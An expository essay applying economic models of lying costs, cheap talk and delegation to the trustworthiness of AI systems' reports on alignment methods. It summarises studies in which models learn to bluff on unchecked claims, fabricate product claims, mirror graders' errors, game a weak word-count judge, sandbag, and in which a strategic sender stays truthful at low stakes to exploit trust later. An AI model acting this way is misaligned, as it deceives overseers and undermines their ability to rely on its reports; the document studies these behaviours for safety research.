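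The cost shapes also respond differently to higher stakes. With a quadratic cost, inflation grows smoothly from the start. With a proportional cost of 0.4, a sender stays exactly truthful until the stakes double, when k/S reaches 2b. Beyond that, truth-telling breaks down. Where senders with different true values still send different reports, they balance the gain from passing for a higher type against the added lying cost, and reports rise by 2b/(k/S) for each unit of true value. At four times the stakes, the effective cost k/S is 0.1 and reports are double the truth, so a method worth 0.3 gets 0.6. A reader could still recover the value, but would have to divide by 2 instead of subtracting a constant. Reports reach the ceiling of 1 at a true value of 0.5, and some senders below that point also jump to 1.

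With a fixed cost of 0.02, the sender is also exact until the stakes double. It then begins to lie, and a larger lie costs it no more than a smaller one. A test at ordinary stakes would find no inflation in either system, so a perfect honesty score there would not show how much the stakes could rise before the system began to lie.

Real penalties may also have a maximum. *Private Languages* (2026) reports a result by Caskey that bounded penalties can lead senders with low true values to pool. If every true value is possible, only two messages survive. A plausible reason is that a sender already facing the maximum penalty faces no extra penalty for a bigger lie, so the penalty no longer separates it from senders with similar true values. Training signals that cap the penalty for a single answer would be bounded in the same way, though no cited source makes this connection. A cap would matter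 most for the worst methods, which a quadratic cost exposes first.

*Private Languages* relaxes the assumption, made in most models of lying costs, that the true value alone determines what each report costs. Each sender also has a private reference point that shifts these costs, so the same report can cost two senders different amounts even if their true values are the same. Two AI systems from different training runs might differ in this way, and a reader could not then apply a correction learned from one to the other.

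### Acting on the report or handing over the decision

A reader who cannot fully trust a report can instead delegate the decision to the sender, at a loss of b². Dessein (2002) compared delegation with cheap talk in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* and found that the reader does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the reader's uncertainty about the facts. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the reader worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

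In the model with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, delegation is better than cheap talk at every bias for which cheap talk conveys any information. Its proportional advantage is greatest when the bias is small. At a bias of b = 0.01, the reader's expected squared error is 0.0001 under delegation and about 0.003 under cheap talk.

A lying cost can reverse this. The table gives the reader's error at b = 0.1.

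| Arrangement | Reader's expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0.031 |
| Report, k = 0.1 | 0.013 |
| Sender decides | 0.010 |
| Report, k = 0.25 | 0.0045 |
| Report, k = 1 | 0.0002 |

The same equilibrium conditions imply that the two options break even at a k of about 0.13. If a sender starts with k = 1, the stakes would have to rise a little more than sevenfold before the reader would do better by handing over the decision.

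Both errors shrink to zero as the bias does, so Kartik's result that a high enough k favours reports at every bias is not obvious. He shows that when k is at least 1/4, there is always an equilibrium in which all the senders reporting 1 form one undivided group, and that this group is never longer than 4b. The reader's error is then at most (4b)³/12, or 16b³/3. This is less than b² whenever b is below 3/16, so reports are better for small conflicts.

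If the conflict of interest b exceeds about 0.289, the reader does better with reports than with delegation, whatever the lying cost. Ignoring the sender and choosing 0.5 gives an expected loss of 1/12, which is less than the b² from delegating, and reports are at least as good as ignoring the sender.

Kartik proves that some finite lying cost k makes reports better than delegation at every bias, and that a k of 1/4 is high enough for biases below 3/16. For biases between 3/16 and 0.289, his numerical analysis indicates that 1/4 is also enough, but he does not prove it, so the claim that 1/4 works at every bias rests partly on computation. "Better" here follows Dessein's usage, which requires only that one equilibrium with reports beat delegation. It does not show that senders and readers will settle on that equilibrium.

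As the stakes of a decision rise, an AI system's effective k falls. Below the break-even point, the best choice in the model is to let the system decide, even though more now depends on the decision. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that models such as Dessein's assume a known bias, which is unrealistic for an AI system. If a laboratory let a system decide because it believed b was 0.1, and b was really 0.3, its expected squared error would be 0.09 instead of 0.01, which is worse than ignoring the system altogether.

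Herrmann and colleagues treat both the agent's values and its accuracy as uncertain. They find that delegating every kind of decision is rational only if the agent's values nearly match the person's and the person is willing to defer to its beliefs. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational even if the agent is much more misaligned, provided it is accurate enough about that kind. They add that a capable system with the power to act may run into situations, such as high-stakes automated negotiations, that a person deciding alone would never have faced. The comparison between reports and delegation leaves these situations out. If they arise, the system's errors on the problems the laboratory had in mind would be a poor guide to the losses from delegation.

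## View two: training penalises detected lies, not lies

On the second view, the system learns which false statements are penalised, because a training reward can respond only to what a grader sees. Penalties on checked reports therefore do not make the system generally reluctant to exaggerate.

### Detection times penalty

In the earlier example, developers redid one evaluation in ten and penalised errors by 10(m − t)², which gave a lying cost of k = 1. More generally, if graders catch an error with probability q and then impose a penalty of K(m − t)², the expected penalty is a lying cost with k = qK. In the example, q was the same everywhere because developers chose the evaluations at random. In practice, graders can check only some claims. A system could plausibly learn to distinguish a claim about a program's output, which anyone can verify by running the program, from a claim about how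 an alignment method will work on a more capable successor. It would then have a different k for each kind of claim.

With b = 0.1 and K = 10, if graders catch one error in a hundred instead of one in ten, the share of methods with the top score rises from 14 to 68 per cent. If they catch fewer than about one in 1,300, the scores are cheap talk. Developers can offset a small q with a large K if their training method allows it, but no K helps when q is zero. People most need advice on claims with a q near zero, because a reader who can check a claim has little reason to rely on the system.

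Even when graders check a claim, the AI system has some room to inflate it. Suppose graders cannot detect an error smaller than 0.05 and penalise only the part above it. On an unbounded scale, the same calculation gives a constant inflation of 0.05 + b/k, or 0.15 when k = 1. Readers could still subtract this, but they would need to know the graders' detection threshold as well as b/k.

Economists have also studied costs that depend on what the listener comes to believe. In Eilat and Neeman's *Communication with endogenous deception costs* (2023), the sender's cost depends on the distance between the belief its message produces and the belief the listener ought to have held, given how the sender usually reports. A lie that nobody believes therefore has no cost. Their example is Alice telling Bob, when they are outdoors at midday, that it is midnight.

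A second example of theirs can be set in a laboratory. A method is sound with probability 1/3, and the laboratory adopts it if it puts that probability at 1/2 or more. The system knows the truth and gains 1 whenever the laboratory adopts. If deception carries no penalty, the system always says "sound", so the laboratory ignores it and adopts nothing. Now subtract from the system's payoff the size of the change it causes in the laboratory's belief. Calling an unsound method sound moves that belief from 0 to 1, so the loss of 1 cancels the gain of 1, and truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

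A higher cost of deception does not always help the listener. If deception is infinitely costly, the system can commit itself to a looser code, in which "sound" covers every sound method and half of the unsound ones. A method called "sound" then has a probability of exactly 1/2 of being sound, so the laboratory adopts two methods in three. It is wrong one time in three, as often as if it had adopted nothing. The system prefers this code because it raises its expected payoff from 1/3 to 2/3. In the version of the model closest to Crawford and Sobel's, Eilat and Neeman find that raising the cost of deception works like reducing the sender's bias.

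Eilat and Neeman's sender bears a cost for misleading readers even if nobody finds out, so the cost is highest for a false claim that readers firmly believe. On the second view of honesty training, the same claim carries no penalty if no grader can check it. An AI system would resemble their sender only if training made it care whether its readers' beliefs are accurate, and graders who don't know the truth cannot directly reward that.

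### When bluffing pays better than proof

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small language models with a scheme that rewarded an unchecked claim. In their main example, a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm the answer. Tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, so a reward based on tests has to be given for "correct" whenever they find no fault. If the program has a bug that the tests miss, the answer "correct" is a bluff that always earns the reward.

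Let u be the reward for the unchecked verdict. (Bottman and Oblomkov write b, which already stands for bias here.) Let r be the reward for a certificate, which is evidence that a checker accepts, such as the input that exposes the bug. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts the evidence the model offers. On a buggy program, a bluff always earns u, while an honest attempt earns pr on average.

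Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In any group that contains both bluffs and attempts, the attempts score above average if pr exceeds u, and the bluffs do if u exceeds pr. Honesty should therefore survive when pr/u is greater than 1, which for p = 0.66 means r has to be more than about 1.5 times u.

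Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on three tasks. In the first, the model had to say whether a goal follows from facts and rules written in Datalog, a simple logic language. It could certify "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. The experimenters still gave a reward of u for an unproved "derivable", so that it would play the role of "correct". The second task used short Python functions, half of them with a planted bug. The third was grade-school mathematics, where the unchecked verdict was "I don't know" and the risk was that the model would falsely claim ignorance.

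Honesty here means the share of the items at stake (underivable goals, buggy programs or mathematics problems) on which the model gave the verdict that needs a certificate. A run survived if honesty was at least 60 per cent at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20 per cent. In the table, "pre-trained on proofs" marks a model that was first trained with rewards only for valid certificates.

| Task and model | Success rate p before training | Nearest pr/u at which every run collapsed | Nearest pr/u at which every run survived |
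|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs, 3 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, pre-trained on proofs | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs, 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, pre-trained on proofs | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

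No run above 1 ended in collapse. The gaps for Python are wide because runs at 1.25 were still recovering when training stopped, and most entries are based on one or two runs.

The models' initial honesty gave little protection. The three-level Datalog model gave the honest verdict 94 per cent of the time before this training. At pr/u = 0.92, the reward for a bluff was only 8 per cent of u higher than for an honest attempt. Yet in runs where the model's success rate could not affect its reward, honesty fell to between 0 and 0.2 per cent, so any initial reluctance to bluff did not act as a lasting lying cost.

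#### The race below the threshold

When pr/u is below 1, each training step makes bluffs more common. If a checker grades the certificates, training also improves the remaining attempts, so p rises. Honesty recovers if pr/u passes 1 before the attempts disappear. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race. On two-level Datalog with a starting ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four runs fell to between 6 and 48 per cent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent after 160 steps. Over those steps, p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. At a starting ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered.

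To show that the checker caused the recovery, they ran a control called the lottery. It gave a reward of r for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the certificate was valid. The average reward was the same as with the checker at the start, but better certificates did not increase it. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

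They also built a model of the race and recorded its prediction for three-level Datalog at 0.92 before those runs had finished. The predicted chance of recovering within 160 steps was 4 to 13 per cent for each run with a checker, and none of the three recovered. Those three runs ended between 20 and 47 per cent honest, still well above the lottery runs.

#### The dip and the ceiling

When pr/u was just above 1, honesty fell before it rose, because training also rewards the verdict "correct" on programs that really are correct. One model handles both kinds of program, so this push toward "correct" carries over to the buggy ones. To a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only when pr/u exceeds 1 + κ, where κ is the strength of the carried-over push relative to the push from the buggy programs. In this condition, p gives more weight to items on which the model's verdict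 still varies. As the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, κ shrinks and the threshold returns to 1.

On two-level Datalog at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99 per cent to between 84 and 94 per cent, then recovered to at least 94 per cent. On Python at a ratio of 1.25, it fell almost to zero. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained one model only on buggy programs, which sets κ to zero. After ten steps it labelled 92 per cent of buggy programs as buggy, compared with 26 per cent in ordinary training, but by step 30 it also labelled every correct program as buggy.

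The carry-over also works in the other direction. If the reward for finding bugs is too large, a model learns to report bugs that aren't there, so the reward should have a ceiling. For both Python models, the measured strength of the carry-over put that ceiling at a pr/u of about 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, the models called 79 and 78 per cent of correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45 and 52 per cent of them correct.

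These results suggest a schedule in which developers first train with a checker at a high ratio, until p has risen enough to put pr/u above 1 at the lower ratio they intend to use, and then cut the reward. On two-level Datalog, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then cut to 0.95 stayed between 89 and 99 per cent honest for another 100 steps. On three-level Datalog, the high-ratio phase rewarded only valid certificates and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the cut, the model stayed at least 67 per cent honest in all three runs. Without the high-ratio phase, honesty under the same reduced reward fell to between 4 and 15 per cent before partly recovering.

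#### What the collapsed models still represented

The collapsed models still distinguished derivable goals from underivable ones internally. Before the reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two apart. When they applied the same probe to ten two-level Datalog models that had collapsed, a derivable goal still scored above an underivable one 92 to 99 per cent of the time. But the underivable goals' scores had risen, so at its original cut-off the probe classified most of them as derivable, as the models now did. This is dishonesty in the sense the economic models require, since the sender still has the information but reports something else.

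The models were very small by current standards, and Bottman and Oblomkov trained them for at most 200 steps. They say that nobody has tested the threshold at larger scale or on open-ended tasks. If it did carry over to alignment evaluations, developers could reward a system for demonstrating a flaw in a method but would have to trust its verdict that a method was sound. If the system could convincingly demonstrate the flaw in only one unsound method in ten, r would have to exceed 10u. If the Python ceiling also carried over, r should stay below about 22u, or the system would start to find flaws in sound methods. Both limits on r rise as flaws become harder to demonstrate.

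### Naming the penalty and feeling it

Language models acting as sellers in a simulated marketplace faced a similar incentive without any further training. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the models write competing product listings. Each model saw some of its product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and could add claims of its own. The researchers measured fabrication as the share of added attributes that the product's full record did not support. Even with a fixed instruction to be honest, models under competitive pressure fabricated 63 to 80 per cent of the attributes they added.

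The researchers tried six wordings of the instruction, including a polite request, a strict command, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only one made a substantial difference, by describing the damage that false claims would do to the seller's reputation. With that wording, when the models were also told to win at all costs, fabrication fell to 48 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but stayed at 81 per cent for Gemma-3-27B and 72 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

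The marketplace could not check the claims and saw only complaints, some of them from satisfied buyers who complained by mistake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty on the seller's rating that ignores complaints up to roughly the rate that honest sellers attract. Above that rate, the penalty grows with the seller's rating, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so detect fewer of their lies. The penalty is about 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest rating. In the earlier formula, K rises to make up for a falling q.

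The floor leaves room for undetected lying, as does the graders' limited precision described above. A perfectly calculating seller could fabricate just enough to keep its complaints at the floor without penalty. The researchers calculate that it would mislead 2.3 per cent of buyers, or 12.5 per cent if mistaken complaints became four times as common. Language models told to exploit the floor exceeded it by a wide margin and lost their ratings.

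On its own, the penalty barely changed what the models wrote. They cut back on fabrication only when the researchers added a short note after each fall in a seller's rating. The note asked the seller to reconsider whatever might have caused the fall and did not mention honesty. When the models kept the note in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points on the two open models and by 17 and 34 on the two closed ones. Sellers whose ratings could not fall never received the note and went on fabricating. Explaining the link between fabrication, ratings and sales in every round worked much less well and left fabrication near one half.

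The models' weights never changed in this experiment, so it does not show the lasting effects of training. It does fit the second view's account of where restraint comes from, since the sellers' honesty varied with the penalty for being caught. It also shows that a penalty may not affect a model that fails to connect it with its own conduct. Reinforcement learning is less prone to this problem because it adjusts the model's weights directly, whether or not the model can tell why its score fell.

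### Learning what the judge believes

Graders can also wrongly believe they have checked a claim. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the system considers most probable. The two coincide for a capable enough system with enough information, so trainers might hope to produce an honest system by always rewarding true answers.

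Graders reward the answers they believe to be true. If their mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, the answer that earns the most reward is the one the grader would give, mistakes included. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, every system capable of earning the maximum reward in all circumstances will report the grader's opinion instead of its own. They call such a system an evaluation simulator.

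Their second theorem concerns graders who make no mistakes in training but would make some on later questions. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then give identical answers throughout training, so a method that selects only for performance may produce either. They give the example of a system trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may have learned to predict what the engineer would say. The difference appears only when the system is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

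Dishonesty is certain under the first theorem but only possible under the second. Both assume an idealised system that responds optimally to every change in its environment, and the second also assumes that nothing in the training method favours honest systems over simulators. If honesty were easier to learn, training might produce it anyway. Neither theorem estimates how often real training produces dishonest systems.

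We can work out the effect on inflated scores from Kartik's payoffs, though Friedl and colleagues don't discuss them. Suppose graders would overrate one method by e, the system knows this, and its lying cost is now k(m − t − e)², measured from the graders' opinion. Readers subtract b/k as before. The system's best report then leads them to overrate the method by ek/(1 + k). If e = 0.2, they overrate it by 0.1 when k = 1 and by 0.18 when k = 9. Stronger training against misreporting makes the reports follow the graders' errors more closely, and for a very large k readers end up with the opinion the graders would have formed themselves.

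### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the confession training mentioned earlier, which is meant to work even when the grader of the main answer is easy to fool. A further message asks the model for a confession that lists the instructions, stated or implied, that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test can admit it and keep the reward it got by cheating.

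The case for the method is that an honest confession should be easier to get past a judge than a false one. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task on which an honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing and a trick has a 50 per cent chance. The trick is the better choice for the main answer, but the confession has different odds because the model can simply show how the trick worked. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. In terms of pr/u, a denial that works half the time makes u half of r, so the ratio exceeds 1 when p is above 0.5.

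OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in training, designed to provoke cheating, hallucination, broken instructions and scheming. Averaged over these tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That figure is a share of all answers, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so if it had misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its violations. OpenAI says most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, for instance when instructions were ambiguous.

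One experiment tested the method against a weak judge. The model had to write letters in which sentences of 12 and 18 words alternated, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge's accuracy on the main answers fell during training. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. A confession can point to a single sentence, which a weak judge can check even if it can't count the words on a whole page.

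In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed an objective, while the untrained one often expressed uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, which was for sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. The trained model usually admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not always give the reason, which was a warning that the developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent.

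Some researchers outside OpenAI doubt that the training made the model more honest than just asking it to confess would have. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its main answers, but it isn't clear that they gave it any reason to lie in its confessions. The untrained model was already fairly candid. A move from "unsure" to a definite admission could come from checking more thoroughly or from learning what a good report contains. Those are useful improvements, but they are different from overcoming a wish to conceal. A decisive test would need a setting in which the untrained model lies when asked to confess. The word-count experiment comes closest, because the model had learned to trick the judge of its main answers.

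*Split Personality Training* describes an earlier related method, self-report fine-tuning, which taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. Models trained this way also admitted hidden objectives in adversarial tests. The paper notes that this method and confessions both retrain the weights that produce the ordinary answers, so in theory they could make those answers worse.

A more recent experiment shows how little an untrained model may disclose when merely asked for a report. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave gpt-5.6-sol 100 synthetic logs of an AI agent's work. In each log, a first query had returned data and a broader one had not, and the user's question could be answered only with the missing data. Rocchia asked the model to answer the question and then add a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

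Thirty records mentioned the missing data, as did the main answers they accompanied, but neither the other 70 answers nor their records did. Yet when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had left data missing, it said yes for all 110 logs he tried. In a test without records, adding "Be honest in your response" to the request cut the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9. Most of the answers that did mention it added a caveat but still relied on the old data.

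Rocchia's experiment is not a direct test of OpenAI's method, because Rocchia didn't train the model to confess and the model wrote the record together with its answer. The experiment suggests that a separate report doesn't help if the model only repeats its answer there. The contrast between the two ways of asking also illustrates a limit that Barak and colleagues acknowledge, which is that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about and not mention what they didn't think to ask.

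Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four bad habits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. A judge who rewarded every confession would encourage false ones, so the judge has to ask for evidence.

Confessions can do only so much for the alignment evaluation because a judge needs evidence to verify them. If the system rated a method's soundness 0.5 in its notes but 0.6 in its report, it can confess by pointing to the notes, and the judge can quickly verify the admission. If the system never wrote down the 0.5, the judge has nothing to compare with the report. OpenAI's method does not require the judge to know the truth in advance, but it does assume that a truthful account is easier to support than an invented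 one. That assumption fails when nobody can check the number, because the system can write "I reported my best estimate" just as easily when it is false.

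## View three: honesty is a disposition that a sender has or lacks

On the third view, some senders never lie, whatever they could gain, while the others lie whenever they benefit. The reader cannot apply one fixed correction to every report, because an honest sender reports exact numbers and a strategic sender reports numbers as high as suits its interests. The reader therefore has to judge which kind of sender wrote the report.

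Developers' published aims come close to describing the honest kind of sender. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic writes that honesty is not one of the hard constraints Claude must never break, but is close to being one. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made it a default that the assistant should not mislead users, which leaves more room for exceptions. On this view, a system that followed a near-absolute rule would be an honest sender. A system that weighed honesty against other goals would have something more like a lying cost, though perhaps a large one. Both documents state what the developers want, but a reader needs to know what the training achieved.

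### What a favourable report is worth

Suppose half of all alignment methods are sound and a sender can report only "sound" or "unsound". An honest sender reports the truth, and a strategic one always reports "sound". If 90 per cent of senders are honest, then out of every 100 methods, all 50 sound ones and 5 of the unsound ones are reported as sound. The chance that a method reported as sound is sound is therefore 50/55, or 0.91. If only half the senders are honest, 25 unsound methods are reported as sound, and the chance falls to 50/75, or 0.67.

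If a share p of methods is sound and a share h of senders is honest, the chance that a recommended method is sound is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − h)). This chance depends heavily on how common sound methods are.

| Share of honest senders | Chance of soundness after "sound", if half of methods are sound | Same, if one method in ten is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

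A laboratory that required a 95 per cent chance of soundness would have to be about 95 per cent sure that its sender is honest in the middle column and 99.4 per cent sure in the last. It could believe a report of "unsound" without being sure of the sender, because only honest senders make such reports.

With human advisers, h can be a share of a population. But a laboratory may rely on a single AI system, whose copies presumably all share the disposition that training gave it. In that case, h measures the laboratory's confidence in that system. This changes the risk. If the laboratory consulted 100 advisers about one method each, and ten were strategic, it would wrongly hear "sound" about five times. If it consulted one system about all 100 methods, and that system had a 10 per cent chance of being strategic, it would probably hear no false reports, but it would have a one in ten chance of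 hearing 50.

A long run of reports from one sender also gives better evidence of its honesty than a single report does. An honest sender says "sound" about half the time and a strategic one says it every time, so each "sound" halves the odds that the sender is honest. If those odds start at 9 to 1, three "sound" reports in a row reduce the chance of honesty to 53 per cent, and ten reduce it to under 1 per cent. The laboratory has to know that half of methods are sound, since an honest sender assessing a run of good methods would give the same reports. A single "unsound" would prove the sender honest, so a strategic sender that expected more work would have reason to call a few methods unsound.

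### Honest senders and credulous readers on a scale

Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, analysed a richer version in which the reports are numbers. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) describe the model in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*. With some probability the sender is honest and reports m = t, whatever the consequences. With some independent probability the receiver is credulous and acts on every report as if it were true. Otherwise each behaves strategically, and both know the two probabilities. Strategic senders exaggerate, their reports cluster, and strategic receivers discount the reports. Chen also found that a strategic receiver may respond to a bolder claim with a more moderate action.

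An example with a five-point scale shows how this can happen. Suppose the true value is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. Half the senders are honest, half the readers are credulous, and the rest of both groups are strategic. For simplicity, suppose also that a strategic sender wants the reader to rely on the method as much as possible, regardless of its true value, and so always reports 1. A strategic reader who sees 0.75 knows that the report came from an honest sender and responds with 0.75. A report of 1 comes from an honest sender only one time in six. The other five times it comes from a strategic sender, and the true value averages 0.5, so the strategic reader responds to a 1 with 0.58.

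The strategic sender still prefers to report 1 because credulous readers respond to it with 1, which brings the average response to 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a report of 0.75. Strategic readers also discount accurate reports from honest senders, relying on a perfect method only to degree 0.58. A strategic reader's expected squared error is 0.083, compared with 0.125 without any report and 0.0625 if the reader could tell which senders were honest.

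If fewer than 40 per cent of readers were credulous, always reporting 1 would no longer be the sender's best choice. With no credulous readers, there is an equilibrium in which strategic senders report 0.75 about 27 per cent of the time and 1 otherwise, and readers respond to both numbers with 0.61. These senders have no lying cost and report 0.75 only because readers would trust it more than 1 if strategic senders never reported it. Moderate exaggeration can therefore come from a sender with no reluctance to lie, so it is weak evidence for the first view.

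Honest senders also solve a problem in the lying-cost model, where the equilibrium depended on how readers would interpret numbers that no sender reported. Kartik points out that honest senders use every number on the scale, so readers always have some basis for interpreting a report.

Even a tiny chance of honesty can matter. Chen and colleagues proved that as the probabilities of honest senders and credulous readers both shrink toward zero, the only cheap-talk equilibria that can survive are those in which the sender with the lowest true value does at least as well as it would by proving that value. With a bias of 0.1, the equilibrium in which readers ignore the reports fails this test. A sender at 0 wants an action of 0.1 but gets 0.5, a loss of 0.16, while proving its value would bring an action of 0 and a loss of only 0.01. The two-report equilibrium passes because the sender at 0 says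 "low", gets 0.15 and loses 0.0025.

The proof covers only equilibria in which a strategic sender's report never falls as the true value rises. It doesn't help at biases of 1/4 or more, because reports then carry no information in any cheap-talk equilibrium. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion for a lying cost that shrinks toward zero, so a reader who found that reports carried some information could not tell from that which of the two models applied.

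### Do people fall into two kinds?

Experiments with people offer the most direct evidence on whether honesty is a fixed disposition. In an experiment that Uri Gneezy published in 2005, a sender who knew what two options would pay gave a receiver a message stating which one would earn the receiver more. The receiver saw only this message before choosing an option. If the receiver believed a lie, the sender earned more money at the receiver's expense. In a separate comparison, participants divided the same sums directly between themselves and someone else, so they could take more without lying.

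| Gain to the liar | Loss to the other person | Share who lied | Share who took the selfish option directly | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 0.55 |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 0.40 |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 0.58 |

People lied more when they had more to gain and less when the lie did more harm. A graded cost of lying would explain this pattern, but *Would I lie to you?* (Hurkens and Kartik, 2008) showed that the data also fit a simpler account, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie brings. On this account, the stakes change how many people want the selfish outcome but not who is willing to lie for it. The last column gives the estimated share of willing liars among those who want the outcome, which stays near one half. Hurkens and Kartik then ran similar new experiments and could not reject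 this account there either.

That gives the third view some support, but failing to reject an account is weaker than confirming it, and a share that moves between 0.40 and 0.58 is compatible with some sensitivity to stakes. Participants also had only two messages to choose from, so they could not vary the size of a lie. The design therefore cannot test the distinctive predictions of the view that honesty is a graded cost, which concern the size of lies.

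In a common experimental design, participants privately observe a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and the experimenter pays them according to the number they report. Across 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, people gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. This average alone is consistent with three-quarters of people being honest while the rest lie as much as they can, but also with everybody lying by about a quarter of the possible amount.

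The pooled result barely changed with the stakes, even when payoffs were 500 times as large. This is hard to reconcile with a quadratic lying cost. If each extra point in a report pays w and a lie of x points costs kx², the best lie is w/(2k) points, so multiplying w by 500 should make lies 500 times as large, or as large as the scale allows. People who never lie would behave the same at both levels of pay, as the third view predicts.

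The size of the lies fits the two-kinds account less well. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) had participants draw a number at random and paid them according to the number they reported. Among those who lied, the largest group reported the highest possible number. Others lied but reported less than the maximum, which someone who cared only about the money would not do.

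Gneezy and colleagues also found that more people lied partially when the experimenter could not observe the number they had drawn, and when the highest number was less likely to come up. A wish to seem honest could explain both results. A modest lie is as obvious as a large one if the experimenter knows the true number, but otherwise a modest number is more believable than the top one, particularly when the top one is rare. A cost that depends only on the distance between the report and the truth would explain neither result, because neither change affects that distance.

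Taken together, the experiments suggest that people have fixed types that determine whether they lie. The evidence on how far they lie favours neither two fixed types nor a lying cost that depends only on distance from the truth, and a concern for appearances seems to explain much of the behaviour. Applying any of this to AI systems would be a further inference, because their reluctance to lie, if they have any, comes from a different process. The collapse of honesty in Bottman and Oblomkov's small models shows that training can also remove such a disposition.

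### Why a good record is weak proof

Readers who cannot see a sender's disposition might look at its past reports. Joel Sobel showed in a 1985 model that a strategic sender may gain by telling the truth while the stakes are low, because it can exploit the trust this earns once the stakes rise. Suppose an AI system would gain 1 by misreporting a small evaluation and 100 by misreporting an important one later, and that readers would discover the small lie and stop trusting the system. It gains more by reporting the small evaluation truthfully if it thinks the important one has more than a 1 per cent chance of happening. Since an honest system would also report truthfully, a hundred accurate reports on small tasks would leave the laboratory's confidence in the system unchanged.

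Pei (2020), in *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, studied a sender who advises a series of readers, each of whom acts once. In terms of the alignment example, fewer than half of methods are sound, and each reader adopts a method only if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. The sender gains 1 from every adoption and loses c whenever its report is false, even if the lie does no harm. Only the sender knows c. Readers can see every past report and whether it was true.

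Pei first assumes that every possible c is below 1, so that any sender would lie to a reader who took its reports at face value. He then calculates the most that each type of sender can earn if it is very patient. Let p be the share of sound methods, and let C be the highest lying cost that readers consider possible. For a sender with cost c, the maximum is

p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))].

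For a sender with no lying cost, this is also the share of methods that readers adopt on its advice. The table applies the formula to p = 0.3.

| Highest lying cost that readers consider possible | Share of methods adopted | Minimum share of adopted methods that are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 48% |
| Just below 1 | 0.60 | 50% |

A sender with no lying cost benefits when readers think it might be more honest than it is. If they know it has no lying cost, it can do no better in the long run than if they adopted exactly the sound methods. If they think its lying cost might be 0.9, it can get them to adopt nearly twice as many methods, almost half of which are unsound.

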